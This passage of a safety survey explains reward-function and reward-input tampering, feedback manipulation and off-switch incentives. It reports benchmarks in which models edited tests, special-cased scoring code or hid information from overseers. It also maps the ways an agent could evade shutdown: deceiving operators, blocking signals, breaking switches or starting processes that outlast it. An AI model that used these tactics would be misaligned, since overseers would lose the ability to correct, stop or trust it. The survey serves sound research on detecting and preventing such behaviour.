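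On a summarisation task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself for reward, while its accuracy remained at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. But the models were also overconfident when their grades didn't affect reward. On summarisation, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when grades affected reward and 0.55 when they didn't, so only about 0.37 of the inflation came from the link between grades and reward. On sentiment classification, where right and wrong answers are clearer, the gap was about 0.20 when grades affected reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to exploit the reward and still do the task.

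Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is optimal under certain conditions. Suppose manipulating the measurement always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step. After an honest step, the agent can earn at most 1 at each later step, which it could also earn if it had manipulated instead. Manipulating now therefore earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more than working now, however much the agent discounts the future. The result assumes that manipulation is always available and always succeeds, which is realistic when the model only has to write down a high grade, but less so when it has to find and alter protected code.

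In other experiments, researchers give finished models a chance to edit the scoring code and count how often the models do so. These models are no longer in training, so they receive no reward for a higher score. The results measure a tendency that remains after training, and they cannot show that a model wants the score.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gives the most direct count of how often agents tamper with their scoring code. Agents were asked to improve machine-learning programs on three tasks and could edit the script that calculated their score, though nothing suggested that they tamper with it. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of all runs, and where the edited script determined the score, half of all runs ended with a compromised result. When the experimenters scored the work with a clean copy stored outside the agents' folder, no attempt succeeded.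 A control agent that made no edits triggered no false alarms.

The figure of one half needs caution because Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and an early Qwen model, both far weaker than current systems. They also ran two agent designs equally often, and a rate of exactly 0.5 for both models would also arise if one design always edited the script and the other never did. The effect of the external copy is easier to interpret because it follows from removing the path. However, a scripted attacker that could no longer alter the evaluation still cheated in every run by reading the held-out test data during training. Its success rate fell to zero only when the experimenters also blocked access to that data.

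*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested much stronger models on programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions. For instance, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. The agents were told to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so they could pass only by cheating. On tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. In the latter case, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 50% of the time.

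Only some of these cheats count as reward-function tampering. Editing a test does, because it changes the scoring code. Making a program recognise the test and return the expected answer exploits a weakness in the scoring code without changing it. Zhong and colleagues found that the Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating on the contradictory tasks by editing tests. GPT-5 used each of four methods in more than 14% of its cheats, which leaves at most 58% for test editing if each cheat has one label. Multiplying these shares by the overall cheating rates suggests that Opus 4.1 edited tests in about 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 in at most 31%. This estimate is rough because the shares combine runs with two different sets of tools. By this estimate, Opus 4.1 tampered more often than GPT-5 even though it cheated less overall, so the overall cheating rate is not a reliable measure of how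 often a model tampers.

The distinction also explains the effect of file permissions. Making the tests read-only removes the path from the agent's action to the scoring code. This worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, but it did not stop models from writing programs that recognised the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. Instructions made a large difference even when the path was left open. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 responded much less.

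More recent models may cheat differently. *Truthgate* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the benchmark's simpler programming puzzles, and every unprompted cheat was a special case written into the solution rather than an edit to the tests. These results are not directly comparable with the SWE-bench results, since GPT-5 had cheated on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong value. An agent can also change scoring code without editing a file. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, that o3 had replaced the function a scoring program used to measure time.

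Unlike these impossible tasks, the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) can be solved honestly. Thaman gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, in folders that contained grading scripts and other shortcuts. The proportion of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering was one of six categories of exploit and the most prominent one for o3, which used exploits in 11.8% of its runs. Across all models, the two most common categories were skipping required steps, at 31% of exploits, and reading leaked answers, at 24%, so tampering made up at most about a quarter. In one case, a model reasoned that it could improve a reported speedup by changing the number of iterations instead of making the program faster.

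Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models gives some evidence about the source of the tendency. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating good examples. V3 exploited the setup in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two training procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

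Protecting the grading files, checking each step and restricting file access reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, which raised the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for every model, including Sonnet 4.5 (from zero to 1.8%) and Opus 4.5 (from zero to 1.2%). Increases that small could be chance for a single model, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all thirteen.

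## Paths through sensors, beliefs and human feedback

An agent that cannot change its reward code may still be able to change the information that the code receives. Changing this information is reward-input tampering, which the papers call RF-input tampering. In the warehouse, the reward code counts the boxes in a camera image and has no direct access to the number delivered, so the robot could earn reward by holding a photograph of stacked boxes in front of the lens.

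### The sensor between the world and the reward

In the standard diagram of a Markov decision process, an arrow runs directly from each state $S_t$ to its reward $R_t$. In the warehouse, that arrow stands for the camera, its cable and the software that processes the image. None of these has its own node, so the designers cannot use Theorem 18 to ask whether the robot would gain from interfering with them.

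Everitt and colleagues redraw the diagram with two new nodes at each time step. The observation $O_t$ is what the reward function receives, and the parameters $\Theta_t^O$ determine how the state produces that observation. The reward now depends on the observation instead of the state. If the agent's action can affect both the state and the parameters, two directed paths lead to the next reward:

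$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2^O \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The robot uses the path through $S_2$ when it delivers a box and the camera records it, and the path through $\Theta_2^O$ when it holds up the photograph.

Another version of the grid with rocks and diamonds shows how much an agent can gain this way. The agent and the reward function share a camera, which shows the agent's square and the eight squares around it. Each time the agent visits a special square, it in effect tapes a picture of a diamond over one of the nine parts of the camera's view. The picture stays in that part of the view as the agent moves. The reward is the number of diamonds that appear in the goal area minus the number of rocks that appear there.

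Suppose the agent covers the camera's whole view with fake diamonds and then stands where that view includes two squares of the goal area. The reward function counts two diamonds and gives a reward of 2 per step, although the goal area is empty. The 2019 grid contains only one real diamond, so an agent that doesn't tamper earns at most 1 per step. If delivering the real diamond takes 10 steps and covering the camera takes 30, the delivering agent earns $T - 10$ over an episode of $T$ steps and the tampering agent earns $2(T - 30)$. Tampering earns more in any episode longer than 50 steps, even though the user gets no diamond.

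The shared camera restrains the agent somewhat, because an agent that covers its camera can no longer see where it is going. The diagram represents this with a dotted arrow from each observation to the agent's next decision. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its observations informative as well as a reason to fake them. But this restraint is weak if the agent can gather the information it needs beforehand. In the grid, it can memorise the route to the goal area and then cover the camera.

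Separate sensors remove even that restraint. If the warehouse robot steers by a camera on its own body while a ceiling camera counts the boxes, the robot can block the ceiling camera without impairing its own view. Everitt and colleagues note that nothing prevents the agent in such a system from completely manipulating the reward function's observations. Designers who add a second camera as an independent check therefore need to ask whether the robot can reach it.

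### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that rewards should depend on the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its observations. An agent that knows it has taped fake diamonds over its camera still believes the goal area is empty, so it earns nothing. In a diagram drawn from the agent's point of view, where each node stands for a belief, the reward again depends directly on the state. This looks like the diagram that omitted the sensor, but leaving out the arrow from observation to reward is now correct because the observation is no longer an input to the reward. The only remaining paths from the observation parameters to reward run through the agent's later actions. The agent may still gain from cleaning its lens, because better information leads to better decisions, but not from faking what the lens shows.

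Everitt and colleagues reject a simpler remedy, modeled on the one for reward-function tampering, in which the agent would evaluate the future with its current observation function. They argue that designers can usually give the agent a copy of the reward program but rarely know exactly how the state of the world produces a camera image. Belief-based rewards also have practical problems. People may be unable to interpret the agent's internal representation of the world, and that representation may change as the agent learns. Designers also have to base the reward on beliefs about real diamonds rather than beliefs about pictures of diamonds, and the agent may not represent the two separately.

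These rewards could also lead to belief tampering, in which an agent alters its own beliefs so that it thinks it has done well. The 2019 edition claims that none of its agents has an incentive to do this, because each one chooses its current action based on its current beliefs about the future. For example, an agent might have to choose between delivering a diamond and altering its memory so that it later believes it delivered one. Its current model predicts that a diamond will be in the goal area only if it delivers one, so it delivers the diamond.

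Everitt and colleagues supported this claim with a simplified diagram. To represent an agent's beliefs fully, they would have had to place the diagram inside itself as a node, so they drew only the information $I_t$ that the agent has at time $t$. The only path from $I_2$ to the reward $R_3$ passes through the agent's own action $A_2$. They took such a path to give the agent a reason to make its information more accurate, since false information would only lead to worse choices. They acknowledged that the diagram covers many but not all types of belief tampering.

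An agent's information is different from the predictive model it uses to draw conclusions from that information. A robot's record of which aisles it has visited is information, while its rule for predicting which aisles will be blocked tomorrow belongs to its predictive model. In the 2021 edition, Everitt and colleagues made the predictive model a node. If the agent's actions can affect its later model, which we can write as $M_2$, the diagram contains the path

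$$A_1 \to M_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

This path gives some agents a reason to preserve their model. Suppose an engineer is about to install an update that will make a robot avoid the north aisle. The robot's current model predicts that the north aisle is the fastest route, so it also predicts that the update will make the robot's later choices worse. If the robot accounts for this when planning, it has a reason to block the update, even if the engineer is right about the aisle. A robot that plans as though it will always use its current model lacks this reason. The argument for preserving a reward function has the same form.

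The new path is consistent with the 2019 claim. An agent that protects its model is trying to keep its later decisions good by its present standards, and it still gains nothing from deluding itself about how many diamonds it has delivered. But the 2019 diagram had no node for the model, so it could not show whether an agent would resist changes to the model. The 2019 claim therefore does not imply that the agent would leave its beliefs open to correction.

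Whether an agent has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the agent. Some reinforcement learning systems contain a world model and a separate component that searches for policies the world model rates highly. That component often finds policies that exploit errors in the world model and then fail in the real environment. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their claim, because the claim treats the two components together as the agent. If only the policy-searching component is the agent, the world model is part of its environment, and the component may gain from getting it to make false predictions. Everitt and colleagues expect comparatively mild consequences, since a system that acts on false predictions usually becomes ineffective.

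### People who give feedback

A person who evaluates an agent's work is also a kind of sensor. Everitt and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to position its hand so that it only looked to a human observer as if it were grasping the object. Unlike with a camera, an agent may also be able to change what the person wants, remembers or is willing to approve.

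Designers often turn to human feedback because they can't write down a reward function for the task. In online reward modelling, people give feedback while the agent works, and the system uses that feedback to update the reward function. Let $D_t$ be the data a person provides at time $t$, and let $H_t$ be that person's preferences and state of mind. The agent can increase its reward by improving the state, or by using a path through the person:

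$$A_1 \to S_2 \to H_3 \to D_3 \to R_3.$$

Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss this problem in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. A person has to observe an agent's behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can always affect the person. For example, a user reads a post before deciding whether to "like" it, and a content recommender may get more likes by choosing posts that make users emotional. The incentive exists even in a single interaction, although the effect grows over longer ones. Designers can block access to a reward file, but they cannot stop behaviour from influencing the evaluator without also removing the evaluation.

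In another version of the rocks and diamonds grid, the agent does not know what the user wants. A diamond and a rock are each worth $+1$ or $-1$ to the user, with equal probability. The agent can ask an expert, who reports both values correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. The reward function treats either answer as correct. With one diamond and three rocks, and enough room in the goal area, the average results per step are as follows.

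| Whom the agent asks | What the agent then delivers | Agent's average reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | Only what the user wants | 2 | 2 |
| The fool | Everything | 4 | 0 |

An agent that maximises this reward asks the fool. It has not touched the reward code, and the feedback channel is working as designed.

Optimising the current reward function, the remedy from the section on reward code, has a different effect here. An agent that foresees its own later behaviour has an incentive to preserve its reward function, which new feedback would change. The diagram needs four time steps to show the whole path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_3 \to A_3 \to S_4 \to R_4^1$, where $R_4^1$ is the reward that the original function assigns at time 4. If the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it feedback, the agent runs from both. Once one of them has caught it, it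 runs only from the other. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function runs from neither, but it has no reason to seek out the expert either.

An agent could instead treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. Its reward depends on the user's true preferences $\Theta_*^R$, which it never observes directly, so no path leads from the feedback to the reward except through the agent's own decisions. If the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it cannot expect any plan $\pi$ to push them in a chosen direction:

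$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_*^R = \theta \mid \text{states and feedback}) \mid \pi\big] = P(\Theta_*^R = \theta).$$

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user wanting rocks. Visiting the expert will change this probability to 1 or 0, but its expected value is still 0.5. Visiting the fool leaves it at 0.5, because the agent knows the fool always approves. The agent therefore asks the expert, which lets it earn 2 per step on average, whereas any delivery made without advice earns zero on average.

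This result depends on the designers telling the agent how reliable each source is. The agent cannot learn this from experience alone, because it never sees the true preferences and cannot check answers against them. If the designers assume the fool is as reliable as the expert, they in effect omit the arrow from the agent's situation to the feedback it receives. The agent will then learn false preferences from the fool and become confident in them.

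Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that estimates the feedback it would have received if it had followed a safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where only the expert lives, so the agent uses the expert's opinion whatever it actually does. The designers need a policy they already know is safe, and the agent needs a model good enough to predict what would have happened under that policy.

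Developers may also give the evaluator a helper, an AI system that points out errors or warns of attempts at manipulation. Ward and colleagues explain that the helper may make deception harder but does not remove the path through the person's preferences. The helper also has to observe the agent's behaviour, which creates another path from that behaviour through the helper's advice to the person and their feedback. This gives the agent an incentive to deceive the helper as well. If the designers omit the arrow from the agent's behaviour to the helper, they will miss this incentive. Ward and colleagues also worry that the helper and the agent might collude to manipulate the person.

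Giving the evaluator access to the agent's internal workings creates a similar structure. If training can shape those workings in response to feedback, the agent has an incentive to make them mislead whoever interprets them.

Developers could instead change what the agent optimises, for example by penalising it for changing a user's preferences from what they would have been had it done nothing. But the agent would then have a reason to stop the user from developing new interests on their own. Ward and colleagues contrast this penalty with a path-specific objective, which excludes any effect through the user's preferences from the agent's calculation. An agent with this objective does not try to change those preferences or hold them fixed, but it may still change them by accident. For example, a recommender built this way could trap its users in an echo chamber.

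### Early experiments with corruptible feedback

Ordinary simulated environments are poorly suited to studying these paths because the simulator delivers the reward through a channel the agent cannot affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption. They built a three-dimensional environment without it, where all feedback reaches the agent through physical objects it can push around. In one task, the agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks along one axis records its reward.

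Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the system records a reward of 1 by placing the other block, called the offset block, at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 4, it reads a reward of 4 until the system next records a reward and puts the block back. If the agent instead pushes the base block to $-3$, it also reads 4, but this error lasts because the system still places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. The agent reads the reward relative to the base block's current position, so every later reward is 3 too high. The environment can represent both a temporary distortion, such as a user in an unusually good mood, and a permanent one, such as a lasting change in what the user likes.

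*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, uses REALab to test a training method. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. In ordinary training, the agent receives approval for the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback also raises its own score. In decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

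For example, suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled agent chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is an even chance that it has just tampered, which adds 5 to the feedback on average. Working therefore scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so the agent still learns to work.

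Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the feedback it receives. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval for the action $k$ that the agent asks about in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that corruption adds. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

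The last term splits into a product because the agent samples the two actions independently, and it equals zero because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as without corruption.

In the experiments, standard algorithms learned to tamper with the blocks, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The supervisor's approval contained no information about which actions were tampering, so the agents were not simply learning to avoid tampering because the supervisor disapproved of it. However, the experimenters generated the approval artificially and ensured that it correctly reflected long-term consequences. A human supervisor's approval might not.

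The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer. Both papers use the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant makes the user more generous in all their ratings, the assumption may hold. If it persuades the user to prefer whatever is easiest for it to provide, it raises some ratings more than others, and the guarantee no longer applies. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate the assumption, but no method could work without some restriction on corruption. If the feedback is always 7, for example, an agent can learn nothing from it.

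Decoupling also leaves the physical path from action to feedback in place and changes only how training uses the feedback. An agent that tampers more often still records higher scores. If a developer trained ten decoupled agents and kept the one with the highest recorded score, that selection would favour tampering again. The team's second method, based on Q-learning, corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the agent can converge on tampering.

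### What MONA removes and what it leaves

Decoupled approval optimises each action only for immediate approval. MONA, the 2025 training method that also relies on an overseer's approval, does this too but drops the independent sampling. It therefore does not need the assumption that corruption affects all answers equally, but it gives the agent more reason to influence the approval it is about to receive.

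Farquhar and colleagues derive their theorem about MONA directly from Theorem 18. Under MONA, the agent's action can still affect later states and rewards, but no path leads from them to anything the action is optimised for, so the agent has no control incentive on them. If the agent disables a sensor to gain reward ten steps later, training therefore gives it no reward for the step that disables the sensor, unless the overseer approves of that step.

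Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent must push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. There are two boxes, so the agent can block the camera's view with one and then push both into the hole, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. The MONA agent pushed in one box without blocking the camera. Its approval came from a policy that the experimenters already knew to behave well, but when they added noise to the approval, they could still find planning horizons at which an agent did the task without blocking the camera.

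Under MONA, the agent still has a control incentive on the present approval. It may gain from making a human overseer believe that its next action will turn out well, and MONA does not prevent this if a single step is enough. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests in order to pass them later, but the model can still write a program that merely recognises each test and returns the expected answer, because that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make single-step manipulation more likely.

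The theorem also requires that approval not depend on what happens after the action. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary. The data rewarded decisions that used nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's wording, but under MONA it did not. The experimenters then replaced the overseer's approval of the summary with the result that a fixed copy of the decision-maker obtained from it. This added a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval, and the model again learned to convey nationality, this time through how favourable the summary sounded.

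Farquhar and colleagues accept that even when no such path exists, a MONA agent could still carry out a harmful plan over several steps. The first step of the plan may also earn the most immediate reward, and the agent would take it for that reason alone. They think this is much less likely to cause harm than a search for such plans, since most ways of deceiving an overseer over a long period are hard to find by accident.

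## Paths to the off-switch, its operator and the processes it must stop

When an agent's reward or its human feedback goes wrong, the operator can still try to turn the agent off. The warehouse diagrams gave the off-switch a single node, but several things have to happen before a robot stops. The operator must learn that something is wrong, decide to stop the robot and send a signal. The signal must trip the switch, and the switch must halt the processes that keep the robot working. The shutdown mechanism is therefore a chain:

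$$\text{information} \to \text{decision} \to \text{signal} \to \text{switch} \to \text{halting} \to \text{utility}.$$

The last arrow is there because a halted robot delivers no more boxes.

### Where the chain can be missing an arrow

The agent's action may affect any of the five nodes before utility. A simple diagram leaves out all five of these arrows.

| Link | Arrow that a simple diagram omits | How the warehouse robot could use it |
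|---|---|---|
| Operator's information | Action → information | It works where no camera can see it |
| Operator's decision | Action → decision | It persuades the operator that stopping now would ruin a shipment |
| Signal | Action → signal | It stays in a corner with poor radio reception |
| Switch | Action → switch | It breaks the switch with its arm |
| Halting | Action → halting | It starts a second machine that the switch does not control |

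The robot needs only one of these arrows to avoid shutdown. Suppose each attempt means losing one step of work, and the robot would succeed 10% of the time in breaking the switch but 60% of the time in misleading the operator. In the earlier ten-step example, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 40%, so the robot would mislead the operator and leave the switch alone, and making the switch sturdier would not change that.

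As with human feedback, designers cannot simply remove the arrow from the robot's action to the operator's information. Some uses of this path are desirable, such as when the robot drives carefully and so gives the operator no reason to stop it. But the operator also sees no reason to stop a robot that drives carelessly out of view. Designers can distinguish the two cases by drawing one node for the actual hazards on the floor and another for the reports that reach the operator.

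Designers can also cut the last arrow, from halting to utility, by changing what the agent optimises. Theorem 18 then rules out a control incentive on every node in the chain, provided that none of them has another route to utility. This holds even if the designers omitted some arrows from the agent's action into the chain. An operator's decisions could still affect the agent's utility by another route, for example if the operator also assigns its work.

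### Interruptions imposed on the policy

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), tried to design agents that do not learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If we ignore the time the robot needs to go out, this lowers the average value of an outside trip from 1 to 0.5, so the robot has more reason to stay inside. It can reduce shutdowns without touching any equipment, by working where nobody needs to intervene.

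Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. A function $I$ determines from the history $h$ of actions and observations whether to interrupt the agent, and $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at time $t$. The agent chooses action $a$ with probability

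$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not prevent $\pi$ from approaching the policy that would be optimal without them.

An agent that maximises reward while allowing for interruptions can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, the agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second. In the second state, it earns 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth 1.75 or less, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent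 still moves, because it evaluates the second state as if no interruption would occur there. In effect, it ignores the arrow from halting to utility. Some learning algorithms do this automatically, and others only after modification.

In the model, the agent can affect what happens before an interruption, since $I$ depends on the history. The agent might avoid risky places or even damage a physical button. But it cannot change $I$, $\theta_t$ or $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, which Orseau and Armstrong describe as "part of the agent and not of the environment". The diagram therefore has no arrow from the agent's action to the rule that carries out an interruption. On a real robot, that rule is a program, and leaving out the arrow is correct only if the robot cannot alter the program.

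Their results for agents that are still learning also require some interruptions to fail. If every press worked, the agent might never explore the situations in which people press the button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta_t$ approach 1 gradually, for example with the schedule $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$ and natural logarithms, a press would take effect about 86% of the time at step 1,000 and 93% of the time at step 1,000,000. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but reduces exploration. Designers who follow this method deliberately weaken the link between the button and the interruption while the agent learns.

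### A robot with three moves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can disable its off-switch and carry out its plan, wait for the person's decision, or turn itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or presses the switch.

Let $U$ be the value of the plan to the person, and let being switched off be worth zero. A person who knows $U$ and never makes mistakes allows the plan only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is at least as much as the robot can expect from acting or from turning itself off. For example, suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the plan being worth 10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, turning off is worth 0, and waiting is worth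 6. In this case, the robot's control incentive on the switch is an incentive to keep it working.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the person is. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so the robot prefers to disable the switch when $e$ is above 0.4. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, it prefers to do so whenever $e$ is above zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticises the original calculation of the robot's best move because it assumes that uncertainty follows a normal distribution and that human errors follow one particular formula. The paper replaces it with a fully game-theoretic analysis.

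The fixed list of moves is a more serious limitation for finding omitted paths. The robot can disable the switch, but it has no move that makes the person more likely to err, blocks the signal after the person presses the switch, or starts a process that will outlast the robot. Designers could therefore be right that the robot prefers to wait for the person's decision, but still have a robot that misleads the person before waiting.

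Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds some of the missing paths. It builds on Garber and colleagues' (2025) version of the game, in which the person and the robot each observe only part of the situation. In that version, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because waiting itself conveys information. Nayebi also lets the robot send messages, which adds an arrow from its action to the operator's information.

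His agent has separate utilities for waiting, preserving the switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that no gain from the task can make up for refusing to wait or for lying. The paths to the operator therefore remain, but the agent loses utility by using them. However, the proof for a single round assumes the same three moves.

Nayebi's definition of a working switch also omits a causal path. The switch counts as functional in a given state if waiting and then receiving an "off" reply leads to a shutdown state. But the definition of shutdown states includes every state reached this way. Taken literally, this makes the switch functional in all circumstances, even after the robot has cut the switch's cable, so nothing the robot does changes the utility for preserving the switch. Designers could avoid this by defining shutdown independently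 of the command, for example by listing the processes that must have stopped.

### Physical access, repair and manipulation

The off-switch level of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, isolates the causal path through physical access to the switch. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and an interruption may stop it on the way. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a particular tile, and the experimenters can see directly whether it makes the detour. The level has no operator whom the agent could deceive and no signal it could block, so an agent that ignores the tile has shown only that it does not tamper with the switch itself.

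The four conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 are much broader. They require an agent to tolerate shutdown, avoid manipulation and deception, and repair broken safety measures, and they also apply to any new agents it builds. The conditions describe the behaviour designers want, but not how to find every path or make an agent comply.

| Link | Safe interruptibility | Off-switch game | Off-switch gridworld | Soares and colleagues' conditions |
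|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's information | Merged into the history | Left out of the original game | Left out | Covered by the ban on deception |
| Operator's decision | Merged into the history | The robot can only wait for it or bypass it | Left out | Covered by the ban on manipulation |
| Signal | Merged into the history | Left out | Left out | Covered by repair |
| Switch | The interruption rule is fixed | The robot can disable it | The agent can disable it | Covered by tolerance and repair |
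| Halting | Always follows the interruption | Always follows the press | Always follows the interruption | Covered for the agent and its successors |

Later restatements of the conditions are narrower. Nayebi's five-part version requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to prevent or cause a press, to build only successors that respect shutdown, and otherwise to pursue its goal. It does not mention repair. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version, which Thorstad discusses, leaves out both repair and successors. An agent could satisfy Thornley's list and still ignore a broken button, because the list covers only what happens when the button is pressed and whether the agent tries to influence the press.

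In the 2019 edition of their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues adapt three of the conditions to changes in an agent's objective. Tolerance means the agent has no incentive to prevent a change. Maintenance means it has an incentive to keep the user able to make changes, for instance by repairing a communication channel. Temperance means it has an incentive to avoid effects that are hard to reverse and that the user may later object to. They call an agent weakly corrigible if it meets the tolerance condition and strongly corrigible if it meets all three.

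Cutting the causal arrow from halting to utility helps an agent tolerate shutdown but doesn't give it a reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Carey and Everitt point out this weakness in utility indifference. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for agents that ignore future changes to their reward function. These agents will walk across tiles that alter their reward if the tiles lie on the shortest route, and they have no reason to repair the channel through which the user would correct them.

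### Processes that keep running

An agent can let the operator stop it and still make shutdown ineffective. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent able to start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent's reward increases with the number of diamonds, but it can predict that the user wants only a million and that any more will do harm. Once there are a million diamonds, the user changes the reward function. The agent accepts the change, but by then neither of them can stop the process.

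Suppose the process makes 10,000 diamonds a day. It reaches a million after 100 days and 3.65 million after a year. If each of the first million diamonds is worth 1 to the user and each further diamond is worth $-1$, their total value to the user after a year is $1 - 2.65 = -1.65$ million. An agent that evaluates the plan with its original reward function counts all 3.65 million as a gain.

Everitt and colleagues use the example for a change of reward function, but it applies equally to shutdown. The path

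$$\text{action} \to \text{diamond-making process} \to \text{utility}$$

does not pass through the off-switch. Designers can therefore prove correctly that the agent has no control incentive on the switch, even when pressing it will not stop the diamonds. Merging the process with the rest of the state hides the problem, just as merging hid the reward parameters in the grid.

Shutdown may stop the agent from choosing actions without stopping the processes it has already started. To expose the problem, the designers need to separate these two effects. The agent can affect the second by choosing to start a process with or without a working stop mechanism. An agent that expects to be shut down has an extra reason to choose a process that will survive shutdown. But the diamond-making agent would start such a process even without this reason, simply because the process makes many diamonds.

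Temperance covers this case, since it applies to any change that is hard to reverse. The condition on successors does not clearly cover it, because a diamond-making process need not be an agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the reward model to reject plans that take effective control away from the user. They add that this training must take priority over improving the agent's policy, because the reward model has to detect such a plan before the agent carries it out. They leave open whether designers can do this reliably in complex environments.

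### Shutdown experiments with language models

In 2025, the research group Palisade began testing whether language models would interfere with a shutdown that kept them from finishing a task. The models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The experimenters counted the runs in which a model sabotaged the shutdown.

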